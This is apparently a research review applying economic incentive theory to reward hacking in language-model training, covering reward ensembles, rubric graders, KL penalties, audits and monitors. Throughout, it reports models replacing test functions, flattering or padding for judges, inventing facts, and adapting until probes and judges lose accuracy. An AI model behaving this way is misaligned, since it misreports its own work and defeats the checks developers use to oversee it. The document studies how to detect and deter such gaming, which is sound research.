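*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory directly to AI models. It assumes that the quality of a model's work has *N* dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, and that the evaluation covers only *K* of them. The model has a fixed amount of computation to divide among the dimensions, with diminishing returns on each. This limit replaces the cost of effort in the original theory, and it makes the dimensions compete, as the builder's tasks did.

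Let *w* be the value of a dimension to the developer and *r* the reward for it, which is zero if the evaluation does not cover it. Wang and Huang assume that the model behaves as if each dimension had the weight

λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*,

where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation governs its behaviour, as opposed to objectives it shares with the developer. Their distortion index is this weight divided by *w*. It equals 1 − λ for every dimension outside the evaluation, which is lower than for any dimension inside it.

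Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable, each with a *w* of 1, but the evaluation covers only the first, with *r* equal to 1 for the first and 0 for the second. If λ is 0.5, the indices are 1 and 0.5. If quality rises with the square root of effort, the model divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these indices, putting 80 percent into the first dimension and 20 percent into the second. The developer would have wanted an even split.

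Wang and Huang prove that a model that behaves this way puts too little effort, or at best the amount the developer would want, into the dimensions outside the evaluation, and that the developer loses value as a result. They present this as inevitable under any method of training. But the proof also needs the assumption about the model's weights, which is not one of their numbered axioms. And it covers only the allocation that maximises the model's weighted objective, not how often the model samples a hack before reaching that allocation.

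Because developers can often inspect a reward model, Wang and Huang propose to calculate the index before deployment and use it to predict where the model will overwork or underwork. The index is less reliable for this than they claim, because an index above 1 does not guarantee too much effort. They state that it does for any evaluated dimension if the model has the same returns to effort on every dimension. But if three dimensions are equally valuable, the evaluation gives them weights of 1.2, 5 and 0, and λ is again 0.5, then the first dimension has an index of 1.1. Under the square-root rule it gets only 12 percent of the effort instead of a third, because the second gets 86 percent.

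Wang and Huang's other main result concerns models that use tools, such as a web browser or a database. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and so do some pairs of tools, since the model may use each correctly but combine them badly. If a fifth of pairs matter, 10 tools create at least 19 dimensions and 100 tools create at least 1,090. An evaluation that covers one dimension per tool therefore covers at most 53 percent of the dimensions with 10 tools and 9 percent with 100. They prove that coverage falls towards zero if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. They also conclude that distortion keeps getting worse, but their first result does not establish that the loss rises as coverage falls.

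They reject the idea of one overall judgement covering all the dimensions, because a single number carries too little information. In Baker's model, however, a single score has no distortion if it weights every task in proportion to that task's value. Whether the evaluator can see each kind of work and weight it properly matters more than the number of scores.

Wang and Huang acknowledge that the rest of their argument is conjecture. In their Goodhart regime, the model shifts effort towards the evaluated dimensions and leaves the evaluation as it is. In their Campbell regime, it also spends effort on producing work that is harder to evaluate accurately. They conjecture that a model moves from the first regime to the second once its capability passes some threshold, because further honest work brings diminishing returns while the gain from weakening the evaluation grows. Beyond the threshold,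 a more capable model might produce worse results for the developer. They give a partial argument for the threshold but have not shown in general that the net gain from weakening the evaluation keeps rising with capability.

Their advice depends on the regime. In the Goodhart regime, a developer should evaluate more dimensions, especially those most likely to be neglected. In the Campbell regime, broader evaluation may be self-defeating, because a capable model could weaken the evaluation faster than the developer extends it. They therefore recommend making the evaluation robust before making it broader.

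Replacing the test function fits neither the Goodhart regime, which assumes that the model leaves the evaluation alone, nor the Campbell regime, from which Wang and Huang explicitly exclude changes to the evaluator's code. It also does not require unusual capability, since the model that Li and colleagues trained was small by current standards. Broader evaluation does not prevent it either, for the same reason that a second score gives little protection if one act of falsification raises both scores.

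## Which training methods work like the remedies for distortion?

In their survey, Wang and colleagues divide the methods of reducing reward hacking into three groups. Developers can make the reward reflect more of what they want, limit how hard training optimises it, or change the evaluator as the model changes. A richer reward corresponds to additional performance measures, and a limit on optimisation corresponds to a weaker incentive. Changing the evaluator provides part of the benefit of a supervisor's judgement, which is that a supervisor can react to behaviour nobody foresaw.

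### Ensembles of reward models

Every reward model makes errors, and training reinforces the responses that it overrates. An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models or judges, in the hope that they will not all overrate the same response. Let *J* be the number of judges, σ² the variance of each judge's error and ρ the average correlation between their errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the average error as

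σ² (1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*).

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance falls in proportion to the number of judges. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the variance stays at σ² however many judges there are. In general, *J* judges are worth

*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the effective number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

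Developers usually train all the members of an ensemble of reward models to predict the same preferences, so the members resemble repeated readings of one measure more than measures of different tasks. The economic parallel is a second score with the same weights as the first, such as another arithmetic test. Averaging the members' outputs reduces the errors specific to each member but not the errors they share.

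Afrin and Shihab prove that disagreement between the judges cannot reveal an error they all share. If every judge adds a point for a confident tone, the scores are the same as they would be if confident answers really were a point better, and the judges agree in both cases. Only outside evidence, such as a known correct answer, can distinguish the two cases.

Picking the highest-scoring of *K* responses makes a small error shared by the judges more harmful, because the choice favours responses they overrate. Under certain assumptions about the errors, Afrin and Shihab show that the expected overstatement of the chosen response's quality has an upper limit proportional to √(log *K*). Choosing from 32 responses instead of 2 multiplies that limit by about 2.2.

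They also tested five judges on school mathematics problems, using a small model's attempts. The full ensemble picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, and overstated the quality of its choice less. More elaborate ways of weighting the judges did not pick correct answers significantly more often than a plain average. However, the model solved only 3 percent of the problems, so there were few correct answers to find.

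Earlier work on training reached a similar conclusion. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members shared some error patterns. Ensembles worked better when their members had separate pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, than when they differed only in the final stage.

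### Separate scores for separate qualities

Some reward models score several aspects of a response and combine the scores. Others, called process reward models, score each step of a solution, so a correct answer reached by invalid steps gets a lower score. These methods are closer to what economists mean by an additional measure, because each score measures something the others leave out.

As in the economic model, the result depends on how much reward each score brings for a given effort. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small models on school mathematics with one reward for the right answer and another for the required format. Without any restraint, a half-billion-parameter model concentrated too much on the easier format reward, and its accuracy suffered. This was distortion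 rather than manipulation, because both scores were accurate.

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a particular prompt. A language model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. For a medical question, the criteria might include mentioning a certain risk and telling the patient when to see a doctor.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a rubric reward can mislead, which correspond closely to false and partial readings. The reading is false when the grader credits a criterion that the response does not meet. It is true but partial when the grader applies the rubric correctly but the rubric omits something important.

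To measure false credit, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, and had three stronger models mark the same responses against the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, they counted the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit but all three stronger models denied it.

| Grader used in training | Subject | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
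| Weaker | Medicine | 39 percent, rising to 65 |
| Weaker | Science | 63 percent, rising to 75 |
| Stronger | Medicine | 15–21 percent, no upward trend |
| Stronger | Science | 19–28 percent, no upward trend |

The weaker grader made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds of errors. They gave credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion, implied a point without stating it, or merely mentioned the right topic.

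A better grader did not make up for what the rubric left out. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's responses, while judges who worked without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the responses more complete, which the rubrics rewarded heavily, but less factually accurate, concise and relevant. The natural remedy is to add criteria for the neglected qualities, much as a developer might add boundary cases to an incomplete set of code tests. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) mention a method that adds criteria against known failures, but point out that somebody has to write them.

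Their own method leaves the rubric as it is. At each training step, it removes a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria from the reward and scores every rollout for a given prompt on the same remaining criteria. They trained models on medical and science rubrics and tested them on other sets of questions, with a stronger judge marking the answers. The table gives that judge's average score for an 8-billion-parameter model late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

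| Criteria removed at each step | Medical test | Science test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30 percent | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50 percent | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Randomly removing criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. On the science test, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points when half the criteria were removed at each step.

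Randomly removing criteria looks like the coin toss in Ederer and colleagues' model, where the agent learns only afterwards which task will count. But the coin toss balances effort only if the agent is risk-averse, and nothing in the training procedure corresponds to risk aversion. Yang and colleagues show that random removal leaves the average push on each response the same, apart from a change of scale. It mainly adds noise, most of all for responses whose advantage depends on a single criterion. They suggest, as an intuition rather than an established explanation, that this keeps the model from relying on any one criterion, just as randomly switching off parts of a neural network keeps it from relying on any one part.

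Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method for the same reason that similar judges weaken an ensemble. If a rubric states one requirement twice and each copy has a 50 percent chance of removal, both are removed only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues improved the results further by grouping similar criteria and removing whole groups.

### Model judges as supervisors

A model judge can also assess a whole response without a rubric. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, asked a language model "Is the answer correct?" and used the log probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. Trained with this reward alone, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from about 30 percent to over 90 percent on school mathematics problems, nearly matching a model trained with the correct answers. A general judgement can therefore be a good reward, at least for a while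 and where answers are easier to check than to find.

As training continued, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model's solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer many times and included phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts attribute the high scores to the evaluator's tendency to agree with whatever it reads. When they averaged the verdicts of four different models, the reward became smoother but accuracy collapsed in the same way, as one would expect if the four shared a weakness.

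The managers in the Pakistani trial ranked each teacher once, at the end of a year, so a teacher could not try thousands of lessons and keep those the manager rated highest. Training with a model judge works roughly that way, by generating many responses and reinforcing those the judge scores highest. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, five passes through 12,519 prompts gave the judge more than 60,000 groups of responses to score. The judge's parameters and instructions usually stay the same during training, so it is in effect a fixed formula for turning text into a score, though nobody could write that formula down.

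This formula may still take account of qualities that a simple rule would miss, and to that extent a model judge corrects distortion as a supervisor does. A supervisor can also notice an unforeseen trick and refuse to reward it next time, but a fixed judge cannot. In Baker and colleagues' model, an employer may withhold a bonus the worker has earned. That problem does not arise here, because the training program always applies the reward. Favouritism remains a problem, since the model being trained can learn whatever style the judge overrates. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and verbosity among the usual exploits, even where the judge follows a rubric.

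Human review usually has the same limitation. People are too slow and expensive to assess every rollout, so developers use a reward model instead. Cost also limits the use of model judges. Yang and colleagues could afford their stronger judge only for periodic tests because it cost twenty times as much as the one they used for training.

The methods in the survey's third group are meant to make the evaluator less predictable by updating it during training. A developer can collect new human comparisons of the model's latest responses and retrain the reward model on them, which is the nearest equivalent of a supervisor who learns from experience. In adversarial versions, the developer alternates between training the reward model and the language model, and each round trains the reward model to give lower scores to the responses that exploited it.

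Updating the evaluator does not help if it has nothing reliable to learn from. Wang and colleagues warn that a model and its evaluator can settle on the same shortcuts, and they cite an experiment in which a model's own judgements, without human data, often failed to produce a dependable evaluator. Rentschler and Roberts's results agree with this, because the collapse occurred when the model was judging its own answers with its current parameters, so the evaluator was changing throughout.

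Giving the evaluator a few correct answers made a large difference. When Rentschler and Roberts supplied them for 10 percent of the prompts, accuracy remained stable, and with only 1 percent it fell slightly. They suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's judgements of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also have helped. It makes the reward very low when the evaluator gives a confident "No", so a bad answer loses far more on a prompt with a known answer than it gains on one without. If so, the method works partly for the same reason as a rare audit with a large penalty.

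### Penalties for leaving the starting model

The usual way to weaken the incentive is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Let π₀ be the starting model, π the model in training and *r* the reward. Training then maximises

average *r* − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the trained model's responses. It is zero if the two models give every response the same probability and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

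Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use the standard solution to this problem. The best model gives a response *y* a probability proportional to

π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β).

The reward appears only in the ratio *r*/β, so 1/β acts as the bonus rate. Halving β has the same effect on the best model as doubling every reward. Developers who use GRPO can therefore change the incentive by adjusting β, but not by multiplying the reward.

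Suppose a starting model solves a problem honestly in 20 percent of rollouts, hacks the grader in 1 percent and fails in the rest. Honest solutions and hacks both earn a reward of 1, and failures earn 0.

| β | Honest solutions | Hacks | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| 1 | 40% | 2% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 3% | 34% |
| 0.2 | 93% | 5% | 2% |

There are twenty honest solutions for every hack at each value of β, just as half the points in the earlier example were false at every bonus rate. A stronger penalty reduces hacks and honest solutions in the same proportion. The table assumes that training finds the exact optimum, but a real training run may drift towards either hacks or honest solutions.

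The KL penalty is the training method most like the remedies for distortion. However, an employee stops when further effort is too tiring, whereas the KL penalty lowers the model's reward for behaviour that the reference model would rarely produce. It therefore discourages both rare hacks and rare but brilliant honest solutions.

A chi-squared penalty discourages rare behaviour much more strongly than a KL penalty does. It averages the ratio π/π₀ and subtracts 1, whereas KL averages the ratio's logarithm. Under KL, the penalty for raising a very rare behaviour from 0.1 percent of responses to 50 percent is about 19 times the penalty for raising a common one from 25 percent to 50 percent. Under chi-squared, it is about 750 times as large. A chi-squared penalty should therefore restrain a model from adopting a rare hack, but it does little about a hack that was already common, and it makes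 it harder to learn a skill that the starting model rarely shows.

### What over-optimisation looks like

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of continuing to optimise a policy against a learned reward model. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the true score, given by a separate "gold" reward model, rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

Later work by Wang and colleagues reported that the pattern also occurs in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and later work by Yang and colleagues found it in training with rubrics. In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, the score given by the stronger judge peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the score given by the training judge rose to 72 percent by step 600.

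The KL penalty has a mixed record. Ackermann and colleagues point out that it slows training and may not improve the result, and that several developers have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. They trained models with and without the penalty on school mathematics problems. The reward came either from a rule that checked the final answer and format, or from a small language model that scored the response from 1 to 5 with access to the correct answer. The table shows the trained models' true accuracy.

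| Reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL results fit the theory of incentives, which predicts that weakening an incentive does more good than harm when the performance measure is bad. With the fairly reliable rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and made little difference to the larger model. With the judge, which the models learned to fool by adding superfluous brackets and formatting tags, the penalty helped both models and kept the larger one from failing almost completely.

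### Gradient regularisation

The last column of the table shows the method that Ackermann and colleagues propose. They assume that small changes in an answer should not greatly change its true quality, so if an extra bracket raises the reward from 1 to 5, the reward is probably wrong. They therefore steer training away from sharp peaks, where a slight change in the model would lose much of the reward, and towards flat regions.

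The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the average reward fastest, and its length is the steepness of that rise. The method subtracts a multiple of the squared length from the objective. At each step, it computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly in that direction and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows how the steepness is changing, and the update uses it to apply the penalty. In one experiment, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the total time hardly changed.

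With reward models trained on preferences, it also did better than a KL penalty. The 3-billion-parameter model's responses beat reference responses 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 52.8 percent with the KL penalty and 44.2 percent with no penalty. But the same language model supplied the preferences and judged the results, so this comparison could miss errors in that model's judgments.

Gradient regularisation is partly like a weaker incentive, but it aims to discourage only the gains that depend on a suspiciously sensitive reward. That would explain how it could raise accuracy even with the rule-based reward, where the KL penalty did not. However, the mathematical argument assumes that responses vary continuously, which is not true of text. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that the method could favour a region where the reward is flat but wrong. A judge that consistently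 prefers long answers might produce such a region, since adding or removing a sentence would change the score very little.

### Clipping and early stopping

Reward clipping puts a ceiling on the reward, like a bonus that stops growing at a certain level of sales. It removes the reason to pursue extreme scores, where a reward model is often least reliable. A hack that earns an ordinary passing score still gets its full reward, because that reward is below the ceiling.

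Early stopping limits the total amount of optimisation. Developers cannot rely on the training reward to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising after the real quality has begun to fall. They need a measure that training does not optimise. Rentschler and Roberts note that stopping when accuracy falls on a set of test problems avoids the collapse but leaves the evaluator as easy to fool as before.

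Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They have the model write responses with the rubric in view, then calculate how much less likely those responses would be without it. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write as if it had the rubric. In all four of their main training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel of stronger judges gave its highest marks. With the weaker grader, the panel's marks peaked in the middle of training, while the grader's own marks were still rising near the end.

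### Removing the hacked part of a reward

A KL penalty weakens the incentive to raise the score without changing which behaviour the score rewards. Beigi and colleagues try to change what is rewarded by finding and removing the parts of a learned reward that training has exploited. Their method, IR³, works on a model that has already been trained and does not need access to the original reward model.

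The starting model and the trained model first respond to the same prompts. A new network then receives one response from the trained model and several from the starting model, and learns to give the trained model's response the highest score. Because the best model under a KL penalty favours a response according to its reward, these scores should approximate the reward used in training. In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and real rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89.

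The next step uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's internal activity as a combination of a few active features from a large set. Each feature adds a certain amount to the reconstructed reward or subtracts it. Given a small set of known hacks, usually 100 to 500, the method marks a feature as suspect if it raises the reward and contributes at least two standard deviations more than usual on those examples. In a test of padding, the suspect features included redundant restatement and unnecessary caveats. The reward then splits into two parts:

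reward = clean part + hacked part.

The developer can retrain the model on the clean part alone, or subtract a multiple of the hacked part as a penalty, much as a monitor might. The table compares these options with simpler methods in an experiment where Beigi and colleagues used a separate reward model to represent true quality.

| Method | True reward | Excess of training reward over true reward |
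|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 3.52 | 1.86 |
| Reward clipping | 3.72 | 1.48 |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 |
| Penalty for length | 3.85 | 1.32 |
| IR³, clean part alone | 4.21 | 0.62 |
| IR³, hacked part penalised | 4.38 | 0.41 |

IR³ also reduced a model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 23.4 percent to 8.2 percent. The comparison with clipping and KL somewhat favours IR³, because it uses labelled hacks and they don't. IR³ can find the features responsible for hacking only if a developer already knows what the hacking looks like, so it could miss a new kind of hack. Different rewards can also explain the same change in behaviour, so the reconstructed features may not be those the original reward model used.

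IR³ can remove from the reward anything that should not have been rewarded, but it cannot add what the reward left out. A hardened score in the numerical example has the same limit.

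## Do audits and monitors deter reward hacking during training?

An employer who suspects falsified figures can check some of them and punish the people responsible. A developer can likewise check the rollouts that passed and lower the reward of those that passed by hacking. An audit is reliable but may take too many resources to run on every rollout, whereas a monitor can run on all of them but makes mistakes. Li and colleagues studied audits. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) examines monitors. Both studies use the same programming tasks, which makes their results easier to compare.

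### The reward for a caught hack

In these tasks, a model solves problems from the website LeetCode and can also write a test function, which the grader runs instead of its own. A pass earns a reward of 3.5, and a solution that compiles but fails earns 0.5. An audit runs the problem's real tests. Li and colleagues also used *Countdown-Code*, where an audit checks the model's arithmetic against the original numbers and target. They audited only passes, much as a lender investigates only borrowers who say they cannot repay.

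Each run lasted 40 steps and started from a model that already hacked in about a quarter of its rollouts. The usual audit budget covered 33 percent of passes in the LeetCode tasks and 28 percent in Countdown-Code. Within that budget, a developer has to choose which passes to audit and what reward to give a hack that the audit catches.

Suppose a group of 16 rollouts contains four hacks and twelve honest failures. The average reward is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 1.34, so each hack has an advantage of (3.5 − 1.25)/1.34, or about 1.68. The table shows what happens if the developer audits all four hacks and changes their reward.

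| Reward for a caught hack | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | 1.68 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 | −1.68 | 0.56 |

As in the earlier group of four, only a reward below that for an honest failure discourages hacking. A reward of 0.5 takes back the gain from hacking, and a reward of −2.5 also adds a fine equal to that gain.

The reward given to caught hacks made a large difference in training. Li and colleagues audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step. When caught hacks received 0.5, 46 percent of rollouts in the last ten steps were hacks, compared with 53 percent in a run without audits. When caught hacks received −2.5, only 0.04 percent of rollouts in those steps were hacks.

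Even auditing every pass did not reliably stop hacking when caught hacks received a reward of 0.5. In three such runs, between 1 and 21 percent of late rollouts were hacks, whereas a reward of −2.5 eliminated them in all three. Hacking probably persisted at 0.5 partly because a model can both solve a problem correctly and replace the tests. Such a rollout passes the audit, so training continues to reinforce replacing the tests.

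The penalty does not have to be large. A reward of −0.25 also suppressed hacking in the one run that used it. In the group above, dividing by the standard deviation gives each hack the same advantage, −1.68, for any hack reward below 0.5.

### Which passes to audit

If *k* of the *K* rollouts in a group pass and the others fail with the same reward, each pass has an advantage of

√((*K* − 1)(*K* − *k*) / (*Kk*)).

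An audit has the most effect when few rollouts pass. When a hack is the only pass among 16 rollouts, one audit changes its advantage from 3.75 to −3.75. When 12 of the 16 are hacks, it takes 12 audits to reverse the sign of all their advantages, and each changes only from 0.56 to −0.56.

Li and colleagues audit whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until the budget runs out. They prove that this order pushes hardest against hacking at a given step, among methods that select whole groups by their number of passes and give every caught hack the same reward. The proof assumes that an audit is worth no more in a group with many passes than in a group with few.

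The next table compares this order with random selection on the LeetCode tasks. Caught hacks received −2.5 throughout. Each range covers three runs, and the result without audits comes from one run.

| Passes audited | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single passes at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups at random | 36–52% |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 0–0.2% |

Ordered auditing, which targets the groups with the fewest passes, also used about half as many audits as either random method. Hacks count as passes until an audit catches them, so a budget set as a share of passes shrinks as hacking declines. On new problems, models trained with random group audits hacked in 49 to 62 percent of responses, while those trained with ordered audits hacked in at most 0.3 percent. The two sets of models did not differ detectably in accuracy on those problems. In Countdown-Code,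 the single run with random group audits ended with 50 percent hacks, compared with 0.08 percent under ordered audits, and its solve rate on new problems was about 5 percentage points lower.

These results seem to contradict the economic argument for random audits, that an agent who knows what the principal will check can safely falsify the rest. The ordered audits are predictable in principle, but this is hard to exploit because a rollout's chance of being audited depends on the outcomes of the other 15 attempts in its group. If all 16 are hacks, the group has the lowest priority for an audit, but its rewards are also equal, so training doesn't reinforce any of the attempts.

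Hacking can still shift to groups that audits rarely cover. In the LeetCode runs where caught hacks received a reward of 0.5, the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes, which the ordered audits rarely covered, rose from about half to over 80 percent. With a reward of −2.5, hacking collapsed within the first ten steps, before it could shift to those groups.

Random audits failed because the hacks they missed gained more than the hacks they caught lost. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) find a similar condition for a different correction. Auditing some responses makes undeserved passes rarer and correct answers more common, provided that the correction outweighs the pressure towards error from the grader's reward. They also show that developers generally cannot detect undeserved passes from what they observe in ordinary training, so the audits have to supply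 new information. Li and colleagues adapted this correction to Countdown-Code, where hacking rose to 65 percent, but the original guarantees do not cover the adapted version.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the balance of these pressures could predict the result of a run. They took the model at the start of training, applied an auditing method to about 1,000 problems and added up the advantages of all the hacks, caught and uncaught. If the total was negative, they predicted that hacking would die out. Predictions based on the sign were correct for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded the prediction beforehand. The size of the total was less informative, since one method with a more negative total than another suppressed hacking less well.

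### Rare audits and heavy penalties

Becker's analysis allows rarer audits if the penalties are heavier. In their survey of the theory, *law, public enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) state this as a rule that the fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection.

One of the corrections that Li and colleagues tested has the same form, although they take it from sampling statistics and do not discuss fines. In Countdown-Code, a pass earns 1.2 and an honest failure 0.2, so the penalty that reverses the advantages lowers a hack's reward by 2, from 1.2 to −0.8. If random audits cover 28 percent of passes, the correction divides this loss by 0.28, so a caught hack loses 7.14 and receives −5.94. The average reward across caught and uncaught hacks is then −0.8, the same as if the developer audited every pass.

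This works if the advantage is a rollout's reward minus the group's average. In three runs that calculated it this way, fewer than 1 percent of late rollouts were hacks. But GRPO normally also divides by the standard deviation, and in the run that did so, 19 percent of late rollouts were hacks. One very low reward greatly increases the standard deviation, so dividing by it offsets most of the penalty. The lowest possible advantage in a group of *K* is −(*K* − 1)/√*K*, which is −1.5 for a group of 4, −2.47 for a group of 8 and −3.75 for a group of 16.

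Li and colleagues work through an example in which a group of eight contains four hacks and four honest failures, and the audits catch one hack. The caught hack has an advantage of −2.42, close to the limit. The three uncaught hacks have advantages of +0.59 each, and the honest failures +0.17 each. Averaged over the number of hacks that the audits might catch, a hack's advantage is about +0.03. It would be +0.94 without audits and −0.94 if the developer audited every pass. The correction therefore removes nearly all the encouragement to hack but does not discourage it.

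The limit on advantages has much the same effect as an offender's limited wealth. When the principal in the earlier example could withhold no more than the agent's bonus, it had to audit nearly three times as often. In the LeetCode tasks, with an audit budget of 10 percent of passes, ordered audits and a reward of −2.5, more than 40 percent of late rollouts were still hacks. Lowering the reward to −11.5 cut hacks to 2 percent about halfway through the run, but they rose to 10 percent by the end and to 45 percent when Li and colleagues continued the training. Doubling the budget to 20 percent while keeping the reward at −2.5 reduced late hacking to below 0.3 percent.

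The two limits differ in how they affect others. When an offender cannot pay a fine, nobody else benefits. But the advantages in a group of rollouts always add up to zero, so penalising one rollout raises the advantages of the others, including any that hacked the reward without being caught.

A developer can also remove the limit on the penalty, which a court cannot do when an offender is too poor to pay a larger fine. Li and colleagues did so by multiplying the change in the audited groups' advantages by 3.1 after dividing by the standard deviation instead of before. An audit budget of 10 percent was then enough to suppress hacking in the LeetCode tasks, with about a third as many audits as ordered auditing normally used there.

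However, scaling up penalties when audits are rare can make a model learn less. In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues tried two such methods with random audits, one scaling the rewards and the other the advantages. Both reduced hacking, but the models' accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 points lower than with ordered audits on the same audit budget. Auditing every pass has the same average effect as these methods but came within about two points of ordered auditing, so the loss seems to come from the randomness. Polinsky and Shavell describe a similar drawback of rare, heavy fines, which expose risk-averse people to a lot of risk. Risk aversion plays no part in a model's training, where the loss evidently came from erratic updates.

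All of these audits used a reliable check that, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, was practical to run on every rollout in both environments. They have not tested a resource-intensive or fallible check. The runs were also short, so they do not show whether hacking would return later.

### Monitors that make mistakes

Wong and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model in three environments. It could replace the tests in LeetCode tasks, flatter patients in a medical chat, and invent facts in short biographies. They ran each arrangement ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. The programming and medical runs lasted 400 steps and the biography runs 200, much longer than the audit experiments.

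There were two kinds of monitor, a probe and a judge. The probe is a small network that reads the model's internal activity. For the programming tasks, it was trained on examples of deception in unrelated settings. The judge is a larger language model that reads the response and scores it for reward hacking from 0 to 10. Its instructions described how the grader worked but not the loophole. The developer flags a response if its score exceeds a threshold, which is set so that few honest responses are flagged.

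In the LeetCode tasks, the usual penalty for a flagged response was 3 points, which left a caught hack with a reward of 0.5. Wong and colleagues counted a run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct answers or if training collapsed so badly that the model rarely solved anything. All ten runs without a monitor met this definition, as did most runs with a penalty based on the probe or the judge.

Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that gave the wrong answer at random in 10, 30 or 50 percent of cases. Those with 90 and 70 percent accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was similar or higher.

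In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis of legal mistakes, acquitting the guilty weakens deterrence because it lowers the expected fine for an offence. Convicting the innocent also weakens it, because a person who may be fined anyway loses less by offending. Deterrence therefore depends on the difference between the probability of punishment for someone who offends and for someone who doesn't.

Suppose that the model honestly solves a share *s* of the problems, while a hack always passes. Without a monitor, hacking earns 3(1 − *s*) more than an honest attempt. A penalty of 3 makes honesty pay better if

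share of hacks flagged − share of honest attempts flagged > 1 − *s*.

Wong and colleagues put the share solved at about 35 percent when hacking takes hold, so the difference must exceed 65 percentage points. The table gives the figures for their monitors. Those for the judge and the probe come from tests on sample responses before the monitored training.

| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Difference |
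|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Judge | 67% | 4% | 64 points |
| Probe | 51% | 10% | 41 points |

Only the 90 percent monitor clearly passes. With it, a hack earns 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, a comparison Wong and colleagues also make. The judge falls just short and the probe well short, so neither would have been a reliable deterrent even if its accuracy had stayed the same. By this calculation, the 70 percent monitor does no better than the probe and much worse than the judge, yet in training it did at least as well as either. The calculation does not account for what happens to a monitor's errors once training begins.

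### Adaptation to monitors

A real monitor's mistakes follow a pattern, and training reinforces the hacks it tends to miss. If its errors were random, it would miss the same proportion of hacks whatever the model did. In the first three runs with the judge, its accuracy dropped by 43 percent. The accuracy of three other judges that played no part in the training dropped by 30 to 34 percent on the same responses, so a second judge would have been a poor check on the first.

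The models also adapted to probes, at first in what they wrote and later in their internal activity. A penalty can damage a monitor even when the penalty seems to have worked. In one run with a sensitive probe, hacking never took hold and the outputs showed nothing wrong, but the share of hacks the probe detected in a collection of known examples fell from 89 to 48 percent.

The four judges were similarly accurate on sample responses before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training. The model trained with the strongest judge solved 19 percent of the test problems, compared with 13 percent for the model trained with the judge that Wong and colleagues used in most of their experiments. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped one model and harmed another.

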